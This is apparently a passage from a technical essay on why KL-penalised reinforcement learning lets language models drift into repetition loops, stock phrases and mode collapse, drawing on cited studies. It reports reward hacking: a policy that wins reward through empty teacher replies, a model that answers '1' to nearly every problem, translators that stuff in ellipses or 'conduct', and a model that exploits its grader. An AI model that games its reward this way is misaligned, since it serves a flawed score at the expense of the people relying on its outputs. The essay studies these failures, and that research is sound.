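K3 adds up to only about 4.0 over the tokens of the ten-copy loop, because the policy is nearly certain of each one. The estimator is unbiased, so its long-run average is still close to 17.4. The other 13.4 nats come from the rare cases where the policy leaves the loop with a token to which the reference model assigns a much higher probability than the policy does. A training log based on a limited number of samples could easily contain none of these cases.

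GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, puts K3 directly into the loss. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient then matches that of the forward divergence, KL(ρ‖π), at each token. This divergence penalizes certainty more heavily than the usual one. If the reference model gives a repeated token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.99, the forward divergence is 1.6 nats and the usual one is 0.64 (treating all other tokens as a single alternative). Deep inside a loop, where the reference model's probability is 0.99 and the policy's is 0.999, the forward divergence is only 0.014 nats. So this penalty, too, is incurred mainly on entering the loop.

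Trained models diverge from their starting points at a few tokens and hardly at all elsewhere. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions that other groups had trained on checkable answers. The next-token probabilities were almost the same as the base model's at more than 83% of token positions in one version and 98% in the other. The average difference was largest near the beginning of the response.

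These few tokens had a large effect. On a set of competition problems, the base model solved about 8% and the second trained version about 25%. When Meng and colleagues let the trained version choose fewer than 4% of the tokens in the base model's responses, the base model also reached 25%. They studied reasoning, not loops. But if so few tokens can determine whether a solution succeeds, the first tokens of a repeat could plausibly determine the rest of a response.

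### Similar answers to different prompts

The objective computes the divergence separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. No term compares answers to different prompts.

Suppose that for every prompt the reference model picks one of ten closings at random. One policy uses the first closing for all prompts. Another gives each prompt a fixed closing but uses all ten across prompts. Under both policies the prompt determines the closing, so the closing adds 2.3 nats per response to the KL divergence. A user who asks many questions will find the first policy formulaic, but the penalty is the same for both. The entropy part of the penalty encourages variety only among responses to the same prompt.

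Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They studied training that doesn't use correct answers. Instead, the model solves each mathematics problem several times and is rewarded for solutions that match its most common final answer. A small model trained this way ended up answering "1" to almost every problem. Its mean reward rose from 1.35 to nearly 2.0, the maximum, while its accuracy fell from 44% to 2.4%.

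The training included a KL penalty with β = 0.005, which was far too weak to prevent this. Even if the reference model answered "1" to a given problem only once in 1,000 attempts, always giving that answer would add 6.9 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.035 units of reward, while the policy gained about 0.64. Ye and colleagues similarly explain that changing only the few tokens of the final answer earns a large reward while adding little KL divergence.

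### Does a longer collapse cost more?

As a remedy, Ye and colleagues exclude the answer tokens from training, so that the policy can raise its reward only by changing its reasoning. They prove that a policy that collapses its reasoning to force agreement incurs a KL penalty that grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. If this held for every collapse, long loops would incur a large KL penalty.

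The proof assumes that the policy deviates from the reference model by at least some amount c at a constant fraction of positions. This is reasonable for a policy that gives the same irrelevant solution to every problem, which resembles the 400-nat answer in the table. A policy that loops doesn't need to deviate that often. Once the loop is under way, the policy can use the reference model's own probabilities, which adds no further KL penalty. The policy then deviates only to start the loop, so the number of deviating positions doesn't grow with the length of the response. If the reference model continues the loop with probability 0.99 per token, the loop lasts about 100 more tokens on average.

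Length does increase the KL divergence if the policy has to stay in the loop without fail. Another 10,000 tokens would add about 100 nats if the reference model gives each one a probability of 0.99, and about 10 nats if it gives each one 0.999. The KL divergence of a very long loop therefore depends heavily on how close to 1 the reference model's probabilities get.

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, training with the remedy stayed stable, which fits their lemma. But their reward gives the model no incentive to loop, because a response that never reaches a final answer receives no reward.

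### Natural sentences and bad plans

A more general worry is that the KL penalty keeps sentences natural but has little influence on the plan behind them, so a policy could pursue a bad plan in good English. The arithmetic supports this. If the reference model recommends some terrible investment once in 1,000 responses, a policy can recommend it every time with a KL divergence of at most 6.9 nats (ln 1,000), however long and well written the recommendation is. The divergence comes from the decision to recommend the investment, because the sentences that follow are already likely under the reference model once that decision is made.

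No person would write a passage that loops, even though each sentence in it can be good English and the reference model may assign each copy a high probability given the earlier ones. The KL penalty depends on the probability of each token given the preceding text. When that text is already odd, a likely next token may make it odder.

### Heavy-tailed errors and bounded rewards

The best-known theoretical account of how a KL penalty can fail relies on very large errors in the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of true quality and an error. They study the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value increases.

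Suppose the error exceeds 1,000 in one in a million of the reference model's responses. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats from the reference model, and its average reward rises by about 10 or more. If the error has a heavy tail, a policy can favor ever larger and rarer errors, so that its average reward grows without limit while its KL divergence shrinks toward zero, even though its responses are on average no better than the reference model's.

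Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of such tails in two open reward models. They also searched for 133-token strings that one of the models would score highly. The best string had a log probability of about −1,340 nats, or about −10 nats per token. Using it in 1% of responses would add 13.4 nats to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. At the same frequency, the loop in the worked example would add 0.12 nats.

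They note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. It does not prevent repetition. Suppose that the reward always lies between 0 and 1. Since the best policy can't do worse on the objective than the reference model, whose KL is zero, its own penalty can be at most 1, and so

KL(π*‖ρ) ≤ 1/β

With β = 0.05 the limit is 20 nats. Always giving the same 200-token answer requires 400 nats, which is far over the limit, but the loop requires only 17.4. If looping raised the reward from 0 to 1, the best policy would loop in 93% of its responses. If it raised the reward by 0.75, the policy would loop in 8% of them, and with 0.5, in fewer than 0.1%. At smaller values of β, much smaller gains would be enough to make looping common.

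Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then the best policy's quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. They doubt that independence holds in practice. It clearly fails for a reward that doesn't penalize repetition, because such a reward overrates text most where repetition has lowered quality most.

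### Whether the penalty itself makes responses alike

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the penalized objective itself makes responses alike, so a policy can lose its diversity by optimizing that objective correctly. Mode collapse means that a policy uses only one or a few of the good responses available.

By the odds formula above, a weak penalty turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, an advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 22,000. When two replies earn the same reward, their odds stay the same as in the reference model at every β, so a generic reply that starts out fifty times as likely as a specific one stays fifty times as likely. To make the two equally probable at β = 0.05, the specific reply needs an extra reward of 0.05 × ln 50, or about 0.2.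 GX-Chen and colleagues use this result in a method that raises the reward of good responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. In their experiments, it increased diversity without lowering quality.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that the penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that π* gives every option a probability above zero if the reference model does, but that probability could be one in a billion.

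Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the reward term instead. In their simplified model, training raises the score behind each outcome at a rate equal to

(probability of the outcome) × (its reward minus the average reward)

When two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the more probable one therefore gains probability faster, and its lead keeps growing. In their view, the KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure". They tested the idea on a grid with four equally good regions. A policy trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus ended up mostly in one region, while dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome recovered all four.

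The two accounts are compatible. GX-Chen and colleagues describe where penalized training ends if it runs to completion, and Sinha and colleagues describe a pressure during training. With a penalty, the reward in Sinha and colleagues' formula has to be the penalized reward, r − β ln(π/ρ). If one of two equally good outcomes becomes more likely relative to the other than it was under the reference model, it earns less penalized reward until the two return to the reference model's odds. A strong enough penalty therefore reverses the drift, rather than only slowing it, if training continues long enough. The grid result suggests that these conditions can fail in practice, though it comes from a toy task with an entropy bonus in place of a penalty toward a language model.

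The theory is unsettled on what happens without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on a pass-or-fail reward ends at the successful policy closest to the starting model. If the network can represent that policy, successful responses keep their original odds relative to one another. Their proof treats training as repeatedly filtering the policy's samples and refitting the policy to those that remain, which doesn't change the odds between equally good responses. Sinha and colleagues' formula follows the gradient directly, and under it those odds can drift.

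A third explanation is the direction of the divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) criticizes the usual KL term as "mode-seeking", meaning that it lets a policy concentrate on one kind of good response and ignore the others. The forward divergence would penalize this, since it grows large wherever the reference model puts probability and the policy doesn't. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a forward penalty also permits collapse when the reward gap is large relative to β. A strategy that starts at 50% reaches at least 99% with a reward advantage of 50β, compared with 4.6β under the usual penalty. The forward penalty is therefore more protective, but at β = 0.001 an advantage of only 0.05 would still bring the strategy to 99%.

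Experiments also suggest that changing the direction of the KL penalty is not enough. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several penalties on a task with many correct answers. The entropy, forward KL and reverse KL penalties each lowered accuracy or let the policy drift further from the reference model's mix of correct answers. A penalty computed only over correct answers did better on both measures.

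For stock phrases, the size and sign of the reward difference matter more than this dispute. Suppose the reference model adds the closing one time in ten. Always adding it contributes 2.3 nats to the KL divergence, while never adding it contributes only −ln 0.9, or 0.1 nats, so the penalty does little to stop the model from dropping the phrase. At β = 0.05, a reward difference of 0.1 in favor of the closing raises its frequency from 10% to 45%, and the same difference against it lowers the frequency to 1.5%.

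## A language model trained with a fixed KL budget

By the arithmetic above, 10 or 20 nats are enough to establish some very odd behavior. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a policy under KL budgets of exactly that size. The policy, playing a teacher talking to a student, used much of its budget early to establish a pattern of empty replies, then continued the pattern with almost no further KL divergence. This is the most direct test so far of the idea that simple, repetitive behavior uses little of a KL budget. The conference version, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), has the same abstract.

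### Close to the model, far from the people

A reference model imitates the people whose writing it was trained on. Developers use it as a stand-in for those people, whom they trust at least to avoid certain things. Even when the imitation is good, a small KL(policy‖model) does not imply a small KL(policy‖people), so it is not reassuring on its own.

Suppose people do something in one conversation in a billion, but the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. Training on human text minimizes KL(people‖model), and this error adds only about 0.001 nats to it, so training puts little pressure on the model to correct the error. A policy that always does the thing has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the model but 20.7 nats from people. If people never do it, the policy's divergence from people is infinite, while its divergence from the model is still 6.9 nats. Cohen and colleagues prove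 that the policy's divergence from people can be infinite even when the policy and people are both arbitrarily close to the model. In their proof, the policy equals the model, including its small chance of doing what people never do.

### What an ideal imitator can't rule out

The theorem in the paper concerns an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction, which assigns a weight to every program that could be producing the actions it observes. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^−L, so simpler explanations start with more weight, and programs lose weight when they predict badly. No computer could run Solomonoff induction in full, but it is a useful model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

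Suppose that the imitator has observed people for a long time, and then something happens for the first time. Call this event E. The proof that a policy can now pursue reward at a limited KL cost goes like this:

1. Take any program in the mixture. Add some code so that it behaves as before until E happens, and from then on searches for actions that earn a high reward.
2. The new program is Δ bits longer, so it starts with 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
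3. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions. No amount of earlier data can favor one over the other, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change.
4. This holds for every program in the mixture. Once E happens, programs that pursue reward hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the policy gives it.

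The log ratio then can't exceed Δ ln 2, so

KL(π‖ξ) ≤ Δ ln 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(h)) + d

Here π is the policy, ξ is the imitator and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. U is the function the policy maximizes, v is the value it has to exceed, and ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The search needs the product v ξ(h) to know when to stop, and the constant d covers the remaining code. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies, which gives a looser limit.)

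Neither the length of the episode nor the amount of training data appears in this limit. More data leaves fewer simple events that have yet to happen, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The policy can also wait for a suitable event, because copying the imitator until then uses none of its KL budget.

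The limit is fairly large in absolute terms. A 200-byte program is 1,600 bits, which would allow about 1,100 nats, so the theorem doesn't show that 20 nats are enough for anything in particular. The theorem is also most useful when the agent observes its own rewards, because U then only has to add them up. In ordinary RLHF the reward model's scores don't appear in the text, so the added code might have to include the reward model, with its millions of parameters.

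Repetition needs a much shorter program, because the code added in step 1 can just copy the previous sentence, without a reward function or search. The rest of the proof still works. This gives the loop a minimum probability under the reference model, which limits how much KL divergence is needed to produce it.

Other ways of measuring distance would not help. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, regardless of how unlikely the outcomes it moved to were. Under a limit on this distance, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the reference perfectly imitates the people it copies. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that any outcome with zero probability under the reference still has zero probability after training.

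### The silent teacher

The policy wrote the teacher's lines, and the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral, wrote the student's. The same base model was also the reference model. DistilBERT, a small classifier, rated how positive each student reply was on a scale from 0 to 1, and this rating was the policy's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

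Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat and couldn't find a value that worked. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer constrained it, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning at all. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a similar problem. Under one prompt, an unpenalized model exploited its grader 49.8% of the time. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the reward hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

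They therefore built the limit into the policy. For each token, the policy chooses what fraction of its remaining budget to use. A search then blends the policy's preferred token probabilities with Mixtral's until the KL divergence matches that amount. After a token is chosen, its log ratio is subtracted from the remaining budget. During the first half of training, the total budget rose slowly from zero to 10 or 20 nats. This budget is fairly strict, since Ziegler and colleagues aimed for similar totals over much shorter texts.

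With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies, and after a few of them the student also gave empty replies. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns only 0.5, but the policy maximized the sum over all replies, and empty exchanges are short enough that many fit into an episode. To illustrate with invented token counts, suppose that a pleasant exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, while an empty one takes 8 tokens. An episode then fits six pleasant exchanges, for a total of 5.4, or 32 empty ones, for a total of 16. The 20-nat policy also switched from double to single spacing between turns to fit in more exchanges, and this change too used up KL budget basically only once.

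A budget of 10 nats was too small for the policy to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies. The policy still used almost all of it to make empty replies more likely, with moderate success. Under both budgets, the first few replies accounted for much of the KL divergence.

The researchers then had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts. The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

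| Comparison | Better teacher behavior | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat policy | Base model in 88.7% | Base model in 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat policy | Base model in 84.7% | Base model in 71.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy in 82.3% | 10-nat policy in 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also continued training with episodes of 512 tokens and the same total budgets. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the policy had half as many nats per token. Once the policy has used the nats needed for the switch, a longer episode only adds more text after it. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total KL divergence instead of the average per token. This advice fits the calculation for loops in the previous section.

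### How much the experiment supports

The KL divergence followed the predicted pattern, large at the start and small afterwards. But the policy repeated empty turns, not sentences. An empty turn is unusually easy to repeat because it has no words to reproduce. The experiment therefore supports the general claim about simple behavior more strongly than the claim about repeated sentences. The best evidence for the claim about sentences is still the measured rise in a sentence's probability with each repetition.

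The setup also meant that silence used less KL than it would in a single long answer. The budget covered only the teacher's tokens, so the student's half of the pattern used none of it. The program sampled the student's replies at a temperature of 0.05, which is close to greedy decoding and so prone to loops. More varied replies from the student might have broken the pattern and forced the teacher to use more of its budget to restart it.

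Cohen and colleagues argue that the silent policy was much further from people than from Mixtral. They doubt that even one human teacher in 22,000, the rate that corresponds to 10 nats, would keep saying nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." This is plausible, but they didn't check any human data. Mixtral's training data may well include worksheets with blank lines after "Teacher:" and "Student:", and after three blank exchanges it is sensible to guess that the document is a blank form. In that case the model's estimate would be partly correct, and the mistake would be treating its training data as a record of how teachers behave.

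There were seven training runs, three with 20 nats and four with 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its policy had learned to earn much less reward than the others. That is reasonable for studying what a well-optimized policy can do with 10 nats, but it means the results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training would produce one. All runs used the same base model and the same kind of conversation. The choice of judge matters less because, although GPT-3.5 was already an old model in 2024, it doesn't take much skill to recognize whether a teacher is talking.

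The paper acknowledges that the experiment also left one premise of the theory untested, that policies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple because maximizing reward gives them a short description. Silence was simple for an unrelated reason, and the reward happened to favor it. This gap matters little for repetitive text, since a loop is simple whether or not it earns the highest reward.

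### Two replies

A commenter on Cohen, Hutter and colleagues' LessWrong post of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* questioned whether imitation is the weak point. The commenter argued that if a situation is familiar enough for an agent to predict what will be rewarded, the agent should also be able to predict what normal behavior would be. Another commenter replied that reward carries over to new situations more easily than behavior does. For example, we can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if we would never have thought of the steps to get there.

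I find the answer convincing for tasks of that kind, but it applies less well to the silent teacher, where the reward was as poor a guide as the imitation. The classifier gave an empty reply 0.5 because the reply contained no sentiment, regardless of whether the student was content. The policy didn't have to extrapolate, because it could try empty replies and get the reward.

Another comment compares the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The commenter suggests applying the KL penalty at several scales, for instance to a summary of the conversation as well as to its tokens. A summary computed from a text can't have a larger KL divergence than the text itself if both are measured against the same reference model, even if the summary sounds unlikely, as "The teacher ignores the student thirty times" does. The proposal could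 therefore help only if a model judges summaries more accurately than it predicts tokens, which the commenter notes would need testing.

### Using the lowest estimate

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is a reference model that gives an action a high probability only if every plausible account of the people does so. It comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by how well they have predicted so far, weighted by their starting weights. It keeps a model if the model's current weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action it then uses the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives:

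ν_α(a) = min ν(a), over all models ν in the set

Suppose three equally weighted models give an empty reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them to 0.27, so a policy that always gives this reply has a KL divergence of 1.3 nats from the imitator. A pessimistic imitator uses the lowest estimate, 0.001, which raises the divergence to 6.9 nats. The lowest estimates for all possible replies usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator requests human guidance with the remaining probability.

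This closes the gap between the model and the people. If the true model of the people is in the set, the lowest estimate can't be higher than the true probability. It follows directly that

KL(π‖ν_α) ≥ KL(π‖people)

so a policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the people. The true model stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight.

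Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem in which it chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. It had about half a million possible models of the human agent it was imitating. Over 32,768 time steps it asked for help about 487 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The guarantee is far weaker than these results. It limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help, and for this problem the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, assuming equal starting weights. It does imply that requests for help eventually become rare.

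Nobody knows how to build such a reference model for language. The exact version is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues say that how to approximate it is an open question. The guarantee also requires that the candidates include the true model and that α be well below the true model's starting weight, which the designers don't know. One substitute is to train several language models and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a failure could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

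That argument would be hard to make for repetition, because every base model in the self-reinforcement experiments gave repeated text a rising probability. If all the models in an ensemble share an error, the lowest estimate contains it too. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a related method that can run on existing models. It favors outputs to which several models give similar probabilities, and abstains if it finds none. They warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the output. The method would then abstain often. It probably wouldn't abstain on loops, since different models give very similar probabilities to what comes next after the fifth copy of a sentence.

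Even a perfect pessimistic imitator would not make loops impossible. The KL penalty for a loop would be at least as large as if it were measured against real human text, but some real documents repeat themselves. Starting a loop would add more to the penalty wherever today's models overestimate the probability of the first repeat, but continuing one could still add little.

### Asking the reference model to edit

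Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, drop the KL penalty and use the reference model as an editor. The policy answers a question, and the reference model receives the question and the answer, with instructions to copy whatever is correct and change as little as possible. Training then pushes the policy toward the edited version a′ by adding the loss

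−η Σₜ log π(a′ₜ | question, a′ before t)

where η sets its strength. If the answer was fine, the edited version is the same and the loss has little effect. The policy can therefore move far from the reference model as long as its answers hold up.

They compared the refiner with a KL penalty and with no constraint, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on general questions and programming problems. Without a constraint, the reward rose and then collapsed. With the KL penalty it leveled off, and with the refiner it kept rising. On four programming benchmarks, a smaller model solved an average of 25.2% of problems before training, 29.3% after training with DAPO, a recent reinforcement learning algorithm, and 33.0% after training with DAPO and the refiner. The refiner made training 48% slower.

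Whether it would correct a loop depends first on the reference model. A model that assigns high probability to a tenth copy when predicting text might still delete nine copies when asked for corrections. In one of the printed examples, the refiner removed an unfinished sentence from the end of an answer that had reached the length limit. But a looping answer fills the refiner's own context with copies, which makes further copying more likely, and the instructions already favor copying. Ma and colleagues don't report a test on loops.

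The second condition is stricter. Training uses an edited answer only if it earns a higher reward than the original:

r(question, a′) > r(question, a)

The filter keeps an edit only if the edit raises the score, so it discards edits that remove repetition when repetition raises the reward or doesn't affect it. The method can therefore correct repetition only where the reward already penalizes it. The filter would also have discarded an edit that made the silent teacher speak whenever speaking earned less reward. Removing the filter isn't a simple fix, because the refiner sometimes makes answers worse, and in Ma and colleagues' experiments these bad edits increasingly held back training as the policy improved.

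## Why rewards favour or overlook repetition and boilerplate

The third premise is that the reward favors repeated and stock text, or doesn't penalize it. By the odds formula, a pattern that doesn't affect the reward stays as common as it was under the reference model, so repetition usually spreads under a KL penalty only if the reward favors it at least slightly. Reward models differ a good deal in how they score such text, even when trained on the same ratings.

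### Doubled titles and added questions

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on people's comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. They then gave two of these models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, pairs of summaries in which one was meant to be worse. The table shows how often each model scored the better one higher.

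| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Title of the post | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Title of the post | The same title twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Human-written summary | The same plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The summaries in the last row came from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, so the added question is out of place. The small model still preferred the version with the question in 65.7% of cases, while the large model did so in only 25.5%. Many other posts in the data do ask for advice, and their summaries may well end with such a question. The small model had probably learned to associate the phrase with good summaries without learning when it fits.

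The large model did better than the small one on the stock question but worse on repetition, where its accuracy was close to chance. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, but the result shows that a reward model can be better at distinguishing who did what to whom without being better at penalizing a repeated sentence.

The two reward models were biased toward longer text to about the same degree, so length doesn't explain the difference between them. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve existing summaries, then checked whether the reward models and other people preferred the improved versions. When the edit made a summary longer, the 6.7B model scored the edited version higher 89.2% of the time, and people preferred it 88.6% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.2% of the time, while the 6.7B model scored it higher 66.0%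 of the time and the 1.3B model 63.6%.

These percentages measure how often one version scored higher, not by how much, so they can't be used directly in the odds formula. A policy would also rarely have reason to write a title twice. The probes are evidence about what a reward model overlooks, and several lines of research suggest where such flaws come from.

### Length as a stand-in for quality

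Raters often prefer longer answers, sometimes because they contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets, and that work from 2020 to 2026 has found reward models whose scores correlate with length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the features that reward models can favor. A policy can add a templated opening like "Sure!" to any answer.

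Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gain from RLHF is due to length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and a KL penalty on three kinds of task, grouped responses into 20-token length bands, and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, training raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens and the reward by 0.82. Within bands, the reward rose by 0.02, so only about 2% of the gain came from anything other than length. That share was 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions, where the answers were already close to the length limit.

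The 2% figure is rough, because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bands. With a stronger KL penalty the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and trained on length alone, with the reward

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

where L is a target length. On the WebGPT questions, simulated raters preferred the resulting answers to those of the supervised model 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. On dialogue the figures were 64% and 63%. The simulated raters may favor length themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation. On the WebGPT questions, picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model gave longer text than training on length did (141 tokens against 118), yet it won only 48% of comparisons.

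The length-only policy did worse without the KL penalty, winning 53% of comparisons on the WebGPT questions even though its answers were longer still. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive text would have incurred a larger KL penalty, so the penalty may have pushed the policy toward more descriptive answers instead. This is plausible given their settings. The target length was 156 tokens, so a 100-token answer earned about 0.64 and could gain at most 0.36 by getting longer. With their coefficient of 0.04, a gain of 0.36 offsets the penalty on 9 nats of KL. The ten-copy loop in the earlier worked example adds 17.4 nats, so its penalty would exceed that gain.

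Long ordinary answers incur a much smaller KL penalty than loops. If a reference model reaches the target length once in 50 answers, a model that always reaches it must have a KL divergence of at least 3.9 nats from the reference. A reward that favours length therefore tends to produce long-winded answers before loops. Loops become competitive when the reward favours lengths that the reference model almost never reaches with ordinary text.

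### Patterns that the training data lacks

Reward models can also overlook repetition because their training data contains few examples of it. Models seldom fall into sentence loops when they sample ordinary text, so the people who compare samples rarely see one. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of gap in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, using a task where they could check every answer. They trained a classifier to tell valid Sudoku grids from invalid ones, using only grids whose last number was 1. It was 96.5% accurate on similar grids, but it accepted 65.9% of invalid grids that ended in another number, compared with 0.1% of those that ended in 1. A policy trained against this classifier reached an average reward above 0.8, although fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

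Pang and colleagues found a natural case of a reward failing to penalize repetition when they trained a German-to-English translator using BLEURT, a learned metric that predicts how experts would rate a translation. Only 58 of the 247,157 rated translations used to train BLEURT were highly repetitive, meaning that more than 40% of their three-token runs were repeats. For very long source sentences, the translator's highly repetitive outputs scored 42.7 on average over the first 45,000 training steps, compared with 42.3 for outputs with less than 20% repetition.

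Repetition on these sentences and the BLEURT score both increased as training went on. A KL penalty applied throughout, but Pang and colleagues report that the problem remained even with a large β. In one of their examples, the translation ends by repeating "and then, you know" over and over.

The two averages come from translations of different sentences, so the comparison is not controlled. Translations of this length were also very rare in BLEURT's training data, which may have made its scores unreliable with or without repetition. If the reward had been exactly neutral, repetition should have stayed about as common as before, but the small advantage of 0.4 points may have been enough to increase it. Alternatively, training on ordinary sentences may have changed how the model handled the long ones. The experiment clearly shows that the reward did not discourage repetition, but it is less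 clear why repetition increased.

A policy can exploit a pattern even if it appeared in the reward model's training data, provided it occurred almost only in good examples. Pang and colleagues trained another reward model to predict, token by token, whether experts would mark an error in a translation from Chinese. Experts had found no fault with 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."). After reinforcement learning, more than three quarters of the translations contained one. In another run, the favored token was "conduct", and the policy wrote that people or countries "have been able to conduct" something in translations about the Zika virus, a missing military attaché and a school sports day.

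That phrase is a template in the strict sense, but it probably incurred a large KL penalty. "Conduct" made up about 0.01% of the tokens in the annotated translations, so a reference model should assign it low probability in most of these sentences. The reward evidently outweighed the penalty, which had a coefficient of 0.1. This case therefore doesn't support the idea that templates spread because they incur little KL penalty.

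A few labeling mistakes can have the same effect. In another Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues labeled 500 invalid grids as valid, out of a million training examples, and made sure that these were the only ones ending in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate overall, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid test grids ending in 7. Soon about 85% of the policy's outputs ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of correct answers.

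### A preference for familiar wording

The likelihood of a text can itself raise its reward. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge familiar and easily processed statements as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting preference typicality bias and measured it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same correctness rating and computed the average log-probability per token of each answer under a base model. Then they fitted a reward of the form

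r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln ρ(y|x)

where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one large base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of two standard deviations in the difference in log-probability, from one below the mean to one above, raised the chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points.

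Although the pairs were matched on correctness, the more likely answers may also have been clearer, so the preference for them may be partly justified. The effect on a policy is much the same either way, since more likely answers still tend to get higher reward.

The strength of the preference depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and checked how often the preferred response was the likelier one. Across five base models, the rates were 56% to 62% on three of the datasets, but only 52% to 56% on the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that log-probability was no better than chance at predicting labelers' choices between summaries from a policy trained on human feedback.

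Where the preference exists, it compounds with the KL penalty. Putting the fitted reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) e^((r_true + α ln ρ(y|x))/β) = ρ(y|x)^(1 + α/β) e^(r_true/β)

Without the bias, the exponent on ρ is 1, and two equally good answers keep their odds from the reference model. The bias raises the exponent, which increases the odds in favor of the answer that was already more likely. For example, if the reference model favors one of two equally good answers by 2 to 1 and α/β = 5, the exponent is 6, and the best policy favors that answer by 2⁶ to 1, or 64 to 1.

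The effect on stock phrases can be larger because they compete with so many alternatives. In the earlier example of the failed driving test, 5% of replies were "I'm sorry to hear that" and the other 95% were spread over 1,000 specific wordings. If all the replies are equally good and α/β is 1, the generic reply rises from 5% to 73%. With α/β = 5, it is practically certain. In this model, a weaker KL penalty makes the problem worse, since a smaller β raises the exponent.

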